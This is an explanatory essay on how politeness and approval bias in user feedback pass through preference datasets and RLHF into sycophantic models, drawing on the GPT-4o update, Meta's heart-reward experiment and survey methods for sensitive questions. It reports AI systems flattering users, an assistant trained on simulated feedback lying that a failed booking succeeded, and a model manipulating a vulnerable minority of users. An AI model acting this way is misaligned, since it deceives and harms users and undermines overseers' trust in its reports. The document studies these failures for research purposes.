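An earlier project, funded by OpenAI, aimed to turn interviews into something a developer could train on. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about deliberately divisive topics, such as how an AI should respond to someone who asks for advice about abortion. The chatbot helped each person describe the value behind their opinion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers used these judgements to link the values into a network called a moral graph.

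About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. But the chatbot's influence could spread further here than in an ordinary interview. If it turned a blunt opinion into a gracious description of a value, the person might gladly accept the improvement, and other participants would then judge the chatbot's wording. The paper covers collecting and combining values, and leaves training a model on the result to later work.

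Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used interviews for a narrower purpose. A language model asked people what they wanted, for example which articles they would like to read, then tried to predict their choices in new cases. It used their answers as context, not as training data. The model's questions often produced more useful information than instructions or examples that people wrote themselves.

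Unlike Anthropic's studies, this approach checks what people say they prefer against what they choose. If someone tells the model that they love long articles on economics and then never chooses one, the prediction will fail. But the check would miss a preference that the questions had changed, because someone who became interested in economics through the questions might then choose those articles.

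Researchers outside AI companies are also adopting the method. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an open-source platform that lets social scientists use a language model to conduct interviews on almost any topic. They designed it for research rather than for collecting training data.

Anthropic announced in March 2026 that its next interviews would ask a small group of users whether Claude was making their lives better in the ways they wanted. Earlier studies were mostly about AI in general, but in this one Claude would ask about itself. The terms for sessions after 23 March 2026 allow Anthropic to compare answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude, and to follow the same person across studies. The comparison could show whether people who say that Claude helps them also use it more. But people can use a product often without thinking that it improves their lives, so usage data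 wouldn't show whether they would have given a different interviewer the same answer.

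## How would a biased answer pass through a preference dataset into a model?

A training algorithm can't make allowances for a respondent who was being kind, as a person reading the interview transcript could. Whether the kindness does any harm therefore depends on how the reward is calculated from the ratings.

Suppose a user privately thinks an answer deserves u points but reports r. The difference is the bias, b:

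r = u + b.

If someone would rate an answer 3 out of 5 on an anonymous form but rates it 4 when the assistant asks, u is 3 and b is 1. Politeness could produce b, but so could a demand effect or a leading question, and b can be negative.

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers. Developers usually describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

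σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two equally good answers each win half the time. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units gives 88%. For simplicity, let one point on a rating scale equal one unit in this formula, although the real conversion could be quite different. If people choose according to their biased ratings, the chance of preferring A becomes

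σ((u_A − u_B) + (b_A − b_B)).

Only the difference between the two biases matters, so the effect on training depends on how the bias varies from one answer to another.

### Three kinds of politeness bonus

In the simplest case, a polite user adds the same bonus to every answer. Answers worth 3 and 4 become 3.5 and 4.5, and the better one is still preferred 73% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons fix a reward only up to an added constant, so a reward model cannot learn a bonus that every answer shares. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model.) The bonus would distort only averages, as an interviewer's constant shift does.

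A constant bonus is hard to sustain near the top of a scale, because an answer worth 4.8 out of 5 has little room for another half point. Politeness may also be greatest where there is most to be polite about. Suppose it closes 40% of the distance between the true rating and the top of a 5-point scale. Then

r = u + 0.4(5 − u) = 2 + 0.6u,

and answers worth 2 and 4 get ratings of 3.2 and 4.4. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, and the better answer's chance of winning falls from 88% to 77%.

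Collecting more data helps with this kind of bias. If the bias shrinks the difference between two answers of similar quality to 0.6 of its true size, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²) to detect it as clearly. Other consequences are harder to fix with more data. If people are polite about bedtime stories and blunt about computer code, an improvement worth one point raises a story's rating by only 0.6 points but raises the code's rating by a full point, so training will give too little weight to improving stories. A team that reviews every answer rated below 3 will also miss an answer that deserved a 2 but was politely rated 3 or higher.

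A rating bonus does the most damage when it depends on something other than quality, such as warmth. Suppose a warm assistant gives an answer that deserves a 3.4 and a plain one gives an answer that deserves a 3.7. The user finds the warm assistant harder to mark down, so they add 0.5 to its rating but only 0.1 to the plain one's. The ratings become 3.9 and 3.8, and the warm answer's chance of winning rises from σ(−0.3), or 0.43, to σ(0.1), or 0.52, which makes the worse answer more likely to win.

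This reversal happens whenever the difference between the bonuses (0.4 here) is larger than the true difference in quality (0.3 here). Rankings of answers that are close in quality are therefore the most likely to be reversed. If the warm answer had been a full point worse, it would still have lost most of the time.

Several experiments have tested whether people rate a machine more kindly when it asks about itself. They estimate the average bonus, and later ones suggest that it is small. But a bonus shared by all answers cancels when the answers are compared. To predict the effect on training, we would need to know whether warm answers get a larger bonus than plain ones, and an average near zero could hide such a difference.

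### How training enlarges a small advantage

A change from 43% to 52% looks minor, but training can magnify it. Developers usually reward a model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for straying too far from the model they started with. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training makes each answer's probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(reward/λ).

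A weaker penalty lets the reward change the model more. Suppose the model can give only the warm answer or the plain one, and was equally likely to give either before training. The table shows how often it would give the warm answer after training.

| Penalty, λ | With unbiased ratings | With the politeness bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 88% |

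With strong optimisation, a model that should almost never give the warm answer gives it most of the time. Real training only approximates this idealised case, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what any product would do.

The data used to train the reward model doesn't record anyone's reluctance to criticise. If people go easy on an assistant that apologises, thanks them or mentions how hard it worked, those habits will earn a higher reward and become more common. People might also go easy on an assistant that sounds anxious about disappointing them, and training would then favour sounding anxious.

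Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, just as more interviews can't correct the bias of a single interviewer. A careful developer might call the result a tie in a small sample, but a very large sample would make the developer confident that people choose the warm answer more often, even though they don't think it is better. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data in their analysis, and the bias in the raters' choices still reaches the reward.

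More raters would help only if the new ones had different biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers the case where only some judgements are biased. The paper offers a hypothesis about raters under strain, with illustrative numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to bias from politeness. If a fraction f of judgements has a bias that raises the chance of choosing an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ.

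In the example of the warm and plain assistants, δ is about 0.10. If a fifth of raters are polite, the warm answer wins about 45% of the time. About three-quarters of raters would have to be polite for the two answers to tie. A few polite raters therefore wouldn't reverse the result, provided the model has no information about which raters are polite.

Some conditions also limit the damage. Shapira and colleagues show that training can amplify a kind of answer only if the original model sometimes gives it and sometimes doesn't, and that a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose an agreeable answer beats a critical one 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than the critical answer's because the near-certain defeat carries so much weight in the reward formula.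 If people are polite about small faults and blunt about serious ones, weak optimisation might not favour the agreeable answer. Strong optimisation is less predictable, because a handful of agreeable answers with very high scores can then dominate.

### Paired choices, sliders and thumbs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known collections of paired choices. Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The dataset has about 118,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.

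Politeness towards the asker probably has little effect on these choices. The rater isn't answering a question from the model about how it did, and general goodwill towards the model favours both replies equally, as it would on any two-answer form without an interviewer. A warmer reply could still gain an advantage over a plainer one, but raters seem unlikely to feel rude for choosing the plainer one when both come from the same assistant.

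The setting is slightly less impersonal than a form, because the workers were in the middle of a conversation they had started. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that people who write the prompts and also judge the replies will favour agreement more than independent judges would, since a worker with a mistaken belief may prefer the reply that shares it. This would be a bias towards the worker's own views, and it needn't involve courtesy to the machine.

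Other features of the dataset are more concerning. About 20 people, whom Anthropic identified as its most prolific workers, produced some 80% of the data, so one person's preference for a cheerful tone could have a large effect. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on the helpfulness data predicted people's choices with about the right degree of confidence. That check is useful, but it would not detect a bias shared by all the workers, because the choices used to test the model would contain the same bias.

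Numerical ratings keep some information that paired choices lose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk to language models about topics such as abortion, religion and recipes. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The page recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time. *PRISM-X* (2026), a project on fitting models to individual people, uses both the ratings and the profiles that participants wrote of themselves.

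The slider, like a pair of buttons, doesn't speak to participants, so they had little reason to spare a model's feelings. They may have felt more obligation to the researchers who were paying them. But extra points given out of politeness or obligation would distort ratings more than choices, because even a constant amount added to every rating would cancel only if a developer compared one person's ratings within a conversation.

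A bonus that shrank the gaps between scores would also make the slider a worse measure of how much better one answer is than another. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models, they counted scores within 5 points of each other as a tie. If politeness moved every score 40% of the way to the top of the scale, a true lead of 8 points would shrink to 4.8 and count as a tie.

PRISM shows faint signs that people preferred a sociable manner. They gave higher scores to answers that ended with a question, such as an offer to say more, and lower scores to answers with disclaimers that the model was only an AI. These and other features of style and format explained only 6% of the variation in scores. People may have found the offers useful and the disclaimers tiresome, in which case there was no bias.

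Thumbs up and down are more exposed to bias, mainly because of when people use them. Users judge one reply at a time, usually without an alternative, and most replies get no vote. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot system in production, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They often didn't vote on an early clarifying question, even if it led to a good answer later. A reward model trained on such votes can learn to favor pleasant endings over clarifying questions. The developers judged these reward models unsuitable for training the chatbot directly and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

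A rating that the assistant requests in the chat is more open to inflation by politeness than a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Even if no reward model is trained on such ratings, they can influence which version a company releases. If one group of users gives a warm version 3.9 and another group gives a plain version 3.8, the company may choose the warm one. Politeness cancels out of this comparison only if it raises both scores by the same amount, which it may not do when the versions have different personalities.

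### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time, is the best-known case of users' approval misleading a developer. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

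The thumbs signal was one of several rewards, which are added together. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward has 0.3 times the weight of the main reward, it contributes 0.24 and cuts the honest answer's lead by about half. At 0.7 times the weight, it contributes 0.56 and the flattering answer wins. A signal that looks helpful when a developer tests it separately can therefore change which answer wins when it is combined with others.

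OpenAI's tests before the release were poorly suited to finding the problem. The user trial relied partly on users' votes, so OpenAI was checking the model against much the same kind of approval it had used in training. Its automated tests of behaviour also gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong.

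The votes' contribution to the change is less certain, because the same update altered how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback in general. Neither account describes a test in which the company removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

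### Experiments that train models on approval

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, varied the weight given to users' approval in training the Meta AI chatbot. Its users can add a heart to a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

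| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The trained versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes responded to gibberish by wishing people a fantastic day and saying goodbye, then did it again on the next turn. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the smaller weight and 16% at the larger one.

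The results are especially useful because the users were real and the researchers changed only the weight on the hearts. The 28% increase was from 1 heart per thousand messages to about 1.28. Nearly all the messages in the test got no heart, including those from the version that kept saying goodbye.

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models played the users and gave the feedback. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant lied and said the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to it about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to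 encourage those who rewarded encouragement.

The team then made only 2% of the people in the second setting easy to manipulate and had the rest give sensible feedback. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable 2% from descriptions of their character, and behaved badly only with them. This makes it less reassuring that three-quarters of raters would have to be polite before a worse answer came out ahead, because that calculation assumes the model treats everyone alike. If a model can tell from a conversation which users dislike criticising it, it can learn to be charming with them, however few they are, and plain with everyone else. General tests might miss this, since standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change in the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained.

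Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead began talking people out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter even if only a small minority of users give such feedback, which seems plausible for some settings, such as those where users can't see the failures.

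Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tendency in reward models that developers had already released. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, when the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of replies increased. On the other questions, which were the majority, agreement became less common, so the same training pressure can reduce flattery when the reward favours correction.

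People's preference for agreement also seems weaker than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

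Much of this preference is reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. But where users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was still 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its data may explain part of the difference. People voting for fun on a public site may choose whatever pleases them, while people taking part in a study of values may think harder about what makes a good answer. The projects also differ in their participants and topics, so the comparison can't show which of these factors caused the difference.

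Advice about personal problems may be more prone to flattery than answers to questions of fact. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight language models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of their answers to people seeking such advice, compared with 22% for human advisers. It also found that preference datasets reward some of this behaviour. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that only excitement was associated with favourable impressions of a chatbot. Obsequiousness was associated with unfavourable ones, and uncritical agreement was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

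Flattery can also come from sources other than training on approval. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

### A liking for flattery and politeness towards the asker

The GPT-4o episode and these experiments show what happens when people, real or simulated, like flattery, which is different from being polite to the asker. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister, and a chatbot tells him that he was right. He gives the answer a thumbs-up because he likes it, and he would say the same to a researcher the next day. In the equation, u is high and b is zero. His approval may be a poor guide to what is good for him or his sister, but he has reported it accurately.

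A woman who found the same chatbot's advice useless might give it four stars because it asked her nicely. Her u is low and her b is high. She would tell a researcher that the advice was no help, so having someone else collect the ratings could remove her bias, but not his.

In the Meta experiment, a person who added a heart to "Bye! Sending love!" may have enjoyed the message or may have been returning a friendly gesture, much as people thank a chatbot before they leave. This suggests that ordinary manners can affect a training signal even when nobody asks for a rating, although without such a request it isn't strictly a self-evaluation effect.

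Politeness could reach a model the way flattery did only if people gave kinder ratings when the model asked, and if the extra kindness depended on how the model behaved. The research on flattery is good evidence that a model can learn a consistent bias in people's feedback through training, but it doesn't show that being asked by the model creates such a bias. A test would train one copy of a model on ratings it requested itself and another on ratings a third party collected, which none of these studies did.

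If both biases exist, politeness could also keep people who dislike flattery from saying so. Someone who finds a gushing assistant tiresome would normally give it a low rating, and enough low ratings would train the model to stop. But it is awkward to criticise a friendly assistant when the assistant itself asks for the rating. If those users give it four stars anyway, the model will keep flattering them.

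## Which designs reduce the bias, and how can it be measured?

If someone gives a gushing assistant four stars instead of two only because the assistant itself asked, a different way of asking might bring out the lower rating. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) offers a theory that helps predict which changes would work. Under this theory, people shade their answer to a sensitive question only if four conditions all hold: they have a person or organisation in mind, possibly themselves; they think that person or organisation could learn or guess their answer; they believe it prefers a particular answer; and they expect a different answer to bring embarrassment, a fine, harm to somebody else or some other bad consequence.

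With a chatbot, people may risk no more than an awkward moment. If the theory is right, a design that removes any one of the four conditions should remove the bias. The theory doesn't cover leading questions or one-sided follow-ups, which can distort answers even when people have nobody to please, so those need separate remedies.

### Changing who asks

Third-party elicitation works if users stop thinking of the assistant as an audience. The gain may be small, because the self-evaluation effect averaged around 0.1 standard deviations in the later experiments on computers, phones and robots, with zero well within the margin of error. Context is also lost, since a user who gets a survey by email the next day may have forgotten which paragraph the assistant got wrong. Any wish to please the company remains if its name is on the survey.

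A second chatbot is an inexpensive third party, but users may not always see it as independent. Suppose a chatbot with another name asks a user how a job with the first assistant went. The user may assume that the two share data and that the first assistant will therefore learn the answer, as Heyselaar suspected of people who moved between two laboratory computers. A user who thinks one company owns both will presumably expect the second chatbot to want praise too. In either case, changing the name removes none of the four conditions.

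Users may not believe that the second chatbot is independent, even if they are told so. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, had widely different beliefs about who had sponsored it. Researchers who use a second chatbot should therefore ask people, after the rating, who they thought was asking and who could see their answer.

People filling in a form have no interviewer to offend. Web answers were the most accurate in Kreuter and colleagues' check against university records, but Höglinger and Jann (2018) point out in *More is not always better* that misreporting remained high even in the web answers. The advantage of computers may also be shrinking. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004) cite Weisband and Kiesler's finding that computers helped less with sensitive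 topics over the years, and they expected news about organisations merging their files to reduce trust further. A form also can't explain what "helpful" means, and users may still care who reads their answers.

### Hiding the system and comparing answers

Hiding which system people are judging makes it harder for them to tell which verdict anyone would welcome. Liu and colleagues did this when they had crowdworkers chat with one of six unnamed models. Support for the method comes more from reasoning than from trials. It is also hard to use in a company's own app, and regular users may recognise an assistant by its style. Hiding the name doesn't remove any effect of an assistant's warm manner, which people can still see.

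Researchers can measure how much a name matters by revealing it to only some people. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used a similar method, called an endorsement experiment, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. They asked Mississippi voters for their opinion of the governor and told a random group that he had campaigned for a contested anti-abortion amendment. In that group, 63.1% had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 67.5% of the others. A developer could likewise show two groups the same answer and tell only one which assistant wrote it. The gap in their ratings would include real trust in the brand as well as politeness, so it could justify further study but wouldn't measure politeness alone.

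Asking users which of two answers is better cancels out any goodwill that helps both answers equally. The warmer answer can still have an advantage, and a comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good. A new version might win 60% of its comparisons while most users find both versions useless. Adding the option "neither is good enough" would reveal this, but choosing it means criticising the assistant, so the bias could return.

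### Changing the questions

Asking users "What did it get wrong, if anything?" shows them that criticism is expected, which should make it less awkward to offer. Survey researchers use similar wording. Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced one set of activities as things "that some people have done and some people have not". Blair and colleagues cite work by Belli in which some wordings of a voting question reduced memory errors. That shows wording can improve accuracy, but the problem in that case was forgetting rather than politeness.

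Users may read an invitation to criticise as a demand for complaints, and those who tend to agree or want to please will supply them. A developer can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning half its users to each of two versions. If the average rating is 4.1 with one version and 3.7 with the other, the choice of wording shifts any published average by 0.4 points, though the experiment doesn't show which version is closer to the truth.

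A separate channel for complaints may also help. In Ivey and colleagues' study, participants who reported uncomfortable questions used a button that prompted the AI interviewer to change course and sent the exchange to the research team.

Randomizing the question order addresses a problem in Anthropic's large interview study, where the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Suppose 70% of transcripts sound positive when hopes come first and 58% when worries do. The 12-point gap measures the order effect. The average, 64%, isn't necessarily the true figure, but readers would know how much the order matters. If every question is biased in the same direction, shuffling them won't remove that bias.

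Shuffling questions is easy, but some orders can increase refusals. When Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their questionnaire, people refused indirect questions about politics more often if they had already been asked the direct one. The team therefore never asked the direct question first when it planned to ask both kinds.

Scripted neutral probes restrict an AI interviewer to set follow-up questions. It might have only "Can you say more about that?" and "Can you give an example?", and ask them after both praise and complaints. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* reports that AI interviewers can read questions exactly as written, and describes one that completed a 123-question survey in about half an hour. Researchers could also tell it to ask again if someone said "Liberal" when the choices were "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal". This gets a usable answer without favouring either choice.

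None of this shows that the answers become more accurate, and language models don't reliably follow their instructions. They broke a rule in about half of Austin and colleagues' interviews. Having ordinary software insert the probes from a fixed list would be safer, but the interviewer then couldn't clear up a particular misunderstanding, as it did by asking the visual effects artist whether AI had played any part in a success. A neutral probe also doesn't stop respondents from being polite.

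### Randomised response and list experiments

Survey researchers have two well-known methods that let people answer without revealing their own position. Both address the second of Blair and colleagues' conditions, the respondent's belief that someone could learn their answer.

In randomised response, chance determines some of the answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method after Mississippi's 2011 vote on an amendment that would have declared that life begins at conception. A poll on the eve of the vote found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted against it. The team telephoned people in 19 counties whom the public voter file listed as having voted. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no.

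Respondents tossed a coin in private. They were to say "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and otherwise "no". A "yes" gave little away, because the coin alone could explain it. If π is the share who voted for the amendment, the expected share of yeses is

1/2 + π/2.

Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes, so π is 2 × 0.685 − 1 = 0.37. This implies that 63% voted against, close to the true 65.3%. When the team asked directly, only 40% of those who disclosed their vote said they had voted no.

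The coin method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's variance is 4 × 0.685 × 0.315 / n with the coin, compared with 0.37 × 0.63 / n when people answer a direct question honestly. The coin method therefore needs nearly four times as many people for the same precision.

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a total. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. One group heard four harmless items, such as reading a newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign, and said how many applied to them but not which. Another group heard the same four items plus a fifth, "You received money from a party or politician." The published counts give averages of 1.73 for the first group and 1.93 for the second. Since only the fifth item differed, about 20% must have received money.

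For a third group, the fifth item was voting for a party because of the money. That group's average was 1.96, which implies that 23% had done so. More people seem to have been swayed by money than received any, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even so, the estimate for being swayed was clearly higher than when people were asked directly, while the two methods gave similar estimates for receiving money.

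List experiments are even less precise than coin-toss designs. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias is larger than about 5.5 percentage points. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive item on one, roughly halves the variance.

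### When the indirect methods fail

In the Mississippi study, all the methods can be compared against a known result. The bias figures are averages across the 19 counties, weighted to make the respondents more like the voters.

| Method | People asked | No answer | Error in the share voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19.4% | 23.6 points too low |
| List experiment | 1,352 | about 2% | 14.9 points too low |
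| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | about 0.3% | 6.9 points too high |
| Randomised response | 943 | 13.3% | 4.0 points too high |

The list experiment removed only about a third of the error. It relies on the assumptions that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the other items and that people count the sensitive item truthfully. A statistical test suggested that one of these assumptions didn't hold.

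Randomised response did best, but not everyone followed the instructions. In a practice round about whether they had voted, about 8% said no, though every respondent should have said yes because records showed that they had voted. Of those willing to say how their practice coin had landed, 65% reported heads. One adjustment for people who never tossed a coin lowers the estimated no vote to 55%, which is still closer to the truth than the direct answers.

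Older research is also mixed. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies that could check individual answers. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods, but in two of the six studies randomised response did worse than a face-to-face interview. The studies could detect false denials but not false admissions.

Höglinger and Jann looked for both false denials and false admissions of cheating among 6,152 online workers. Participants could win $2 by guessing how a die would land or by rolling a six. They made the guesses in their heads, so the researchers could work out only how many had cheated. In the other game, the computer recorded the rolls, so the researchers could tell who had cheated. Participants then said whether they had been honest, either directly or through one of three kinds of randomised response. Two kinds did not reduce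 misreporting. The third, the crosswise model, reduced false denials but produced false admissions, so none did better than the direct question.

The crosswise model pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether your mother's birthday is in the first three months of the year. You say only whether your two answers are the same or different. *Nothing but the truth?* explains that people who don't understand the instructions may choose at random. Random answers produce the same estimate as a group in which half the people would truthfully answer yes to the sensitive question. In a survey about cheating, for example, if nobody had cheated but a tenth of respondents answered at random, the method would estimate that 5% had cheated.

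This makes higher estimates hard to interpret. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points higher than direct ones across 141 survey items. Either confusion or more honesty could explain that gap.

Randomised response can also fail in the other direction. In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*) found that people worried that innocent answers would look like admissions. Someone whose coin tells them to say "yes" may say "no" to avoid suspicion. If fewer than half of the people in a coin-toss survey say yes, the formula gives a negative estimate of the share who engaged in the behaviour, as happened in several of the experiments. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or was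 merely described as desirable.

### Are these methods any use for a chatbot?

These methods are poorly suited to most requests to rate a chatbot. They protect people from anyone who might learn their answers, and hardly anyone fears punishment for giving an assistant two stars. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomised response helps more as the topic gets more sensitive. Even on political topics, Blair and colleagues found small biases in many of the 264 list experiments they combined. Direct questions overstated support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points but showed almost no bias on prejudice.

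People who think of themselves as considerate may avoid giving a harsh rating even when nobody else can see it. A list experiment doesn't prevent this, because respondents still know their own answers. If politeness to machines is automatic, as Nass and his colleagues believed, randomizing answers with a coin flip won't remove it either.

Both methods also face practical obstacles. In their usual forms, they handle yes-or-no questions, not five-star ratings. A list total doesn't show what any one person thought of any one answer, so it can't be used to label preference data. Few users would toss a coin as part of giving feedback on an everyday request, such as one for a recipe.

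The methods make more sense in an occasional survey about politeness itself. A company could ask, "Have you ever told the assistant that an answer helped when it didn't?" and give a random group the same question in a list. People might be mildly embarrassed to answer truthfully, and the company would need only a total. But it would need many people to detect a bias by comparing the two figures. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, the bias would have to be above 16 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

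### Checks against behaviour

The Mississippi researchers had official vote totals, but no such record exists of what users think of a chatbot. Users' behavior does provide some evidence, such as whether they come back and how much of a drafted letter they rewrite. People are unlikely to keep a bad paragraph in a job application just to be polite to a chatbot.

These traces are ambiguous. An employee may return because the firm pays for no other assistant, and a user may return because the assistant flatters them. Heavy editing can mean a bad draft or a careful writer. Linking edits to ratings also means keeping more data about people, which could make some less willing to answer.

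Behaviour is more useful for comparing askers than for establishing what people truly prefer. Suppose a company decides at random whether people give a rating to the assistant or on a form. Among those who give four stars, people who used the form had kept 80% of the assistant's draft, while people who answered the assistant had kept 70%. Since they edited the draft before being asked to rate it, this would suggest that four stars reflect a lower opinion of the draft when the assistant collects the rating.

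A correct average wouldn't be enough. If ten polite users rate an answer a point too high and ten angry ones rate it a point too low, the average is right even though all twenty ratings are wrong. Höglinger and Jann make the same argument about surveys whose errors cancel to give the right total. Such errors matter more for training, because a reward model learns from individual judgements.

### An experiment with a good assistant and a bad one

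A company could measure the self-evaluation effect directly by having each participant plan a train journey with an assistant. The plan would either work or have a flaw, with the second train leaving before the first one arrives. Participants given the flawed plan would see the clash on the next screen.

After the task, researchers randomly assign each participant to be asked for the rating by the assistant, a model from another company, or a form. All participants read identically worded questions on a new page after the same short pause. In the 1990s experiments, only the comparison groups had such a break.

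The researchers should also count the people who decline to answer. In Mississippi, the share who refused or said they didn't know ranged from almost none to a fifth, depending on the method. If disappointed users ignore the form but answer the assistant, the form will collect more favorable ratings even though nobody softened their answers to be polite.

The table shows some possible results as invented average ratings out of 5, in the order assistant, other model, form.

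| Sound plan | Flawed plan | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | It makes no difference who asks |
| 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 | People spare the assistant when there is something to criticise |
| 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 3.0, 3.0, 2.5 | People soften criticism to any chatbot, or think the two are connected |
| 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 2.2, 2.5, 2.5 | People complain more to the assistant, perhaps hoping for a repair |
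| 4.5, 4.3, 4.3 | 2.7, 2.5, 2.5 | The assistant gets the same bonus whatever it does |

Without the flawed plan, the first four results would look identical, because satisfied people have little criticism to withhold out of politeness. The Munich robot experiment had this weakness.

The bias would also affect development. In the second row, fixing the fault in the flawed plan is worth 1.8 points on the form but only 1.3 when the assistant collects the ratings. A team relying on the assistant would undervalue the repair by more than a quarter. With the constant bonus in the last row, the team would value the repair correctly.

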